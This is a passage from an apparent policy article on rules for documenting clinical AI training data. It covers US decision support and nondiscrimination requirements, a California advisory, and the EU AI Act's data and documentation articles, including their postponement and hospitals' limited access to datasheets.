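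The regulation places these duties on the hospital and does not require the vendor to supply any documents. One of the 31 source attributes covered the use of demographic variables as inputs, which is the information hospitals needed for the first step. In its 2024 guide for clinicians, ONC said that the decision support requirements would help with the nondiscrimination duties. The agency now cites the nondiscrimination rule as a reason for removing those requirements, although removing them makes the rule harder to follow.

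The California Department of Justice made the same objection under state law in a 2025 advisory. It warned that hospitals may break the law if they use predictions from past insurance claims to decide who gets care in a way that disadvantages groups that have had poor access to it. To avoid this, a hospital needs to know what the model predicts as well as its inputs, as the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied showed.

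A hospital can still ask the vendor for this information, but if the vendor refuses, a small hospital may have to accept that or do without the product.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than any of the American rules. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine, among other things, where their training, validation and test data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what is missing, and whether they contain biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

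Article 11 requires technical documentation that shows how the system meets these standards. The annex that lists its contents requires "datasheets" that describe the training data's origin, scope and main characteristics, how the developer obtained and selected the data, and the labelling procedures. A developer who followed the annex carefully would answer many of the questions in a Healthsheet.

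None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk requirements, as the *National Law Review* reported that month. The requirements will apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes systems that prioritise patients for emergency care. Until the requirements apply, device manufacturers must still prepare the technical file that European device law requires, but that law has no equally detailed list of questions about training data.

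The technical documentation will go to the authorities and to the outside bodies that assess devices, but the Act doesn't require manufacturers to publish it. Hospitals will receive instructions for use, which must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must include information about the training and test data only "when appropriate". A European hospital may therefore have no right to read a system's datasheet, even if it knows that one exists.
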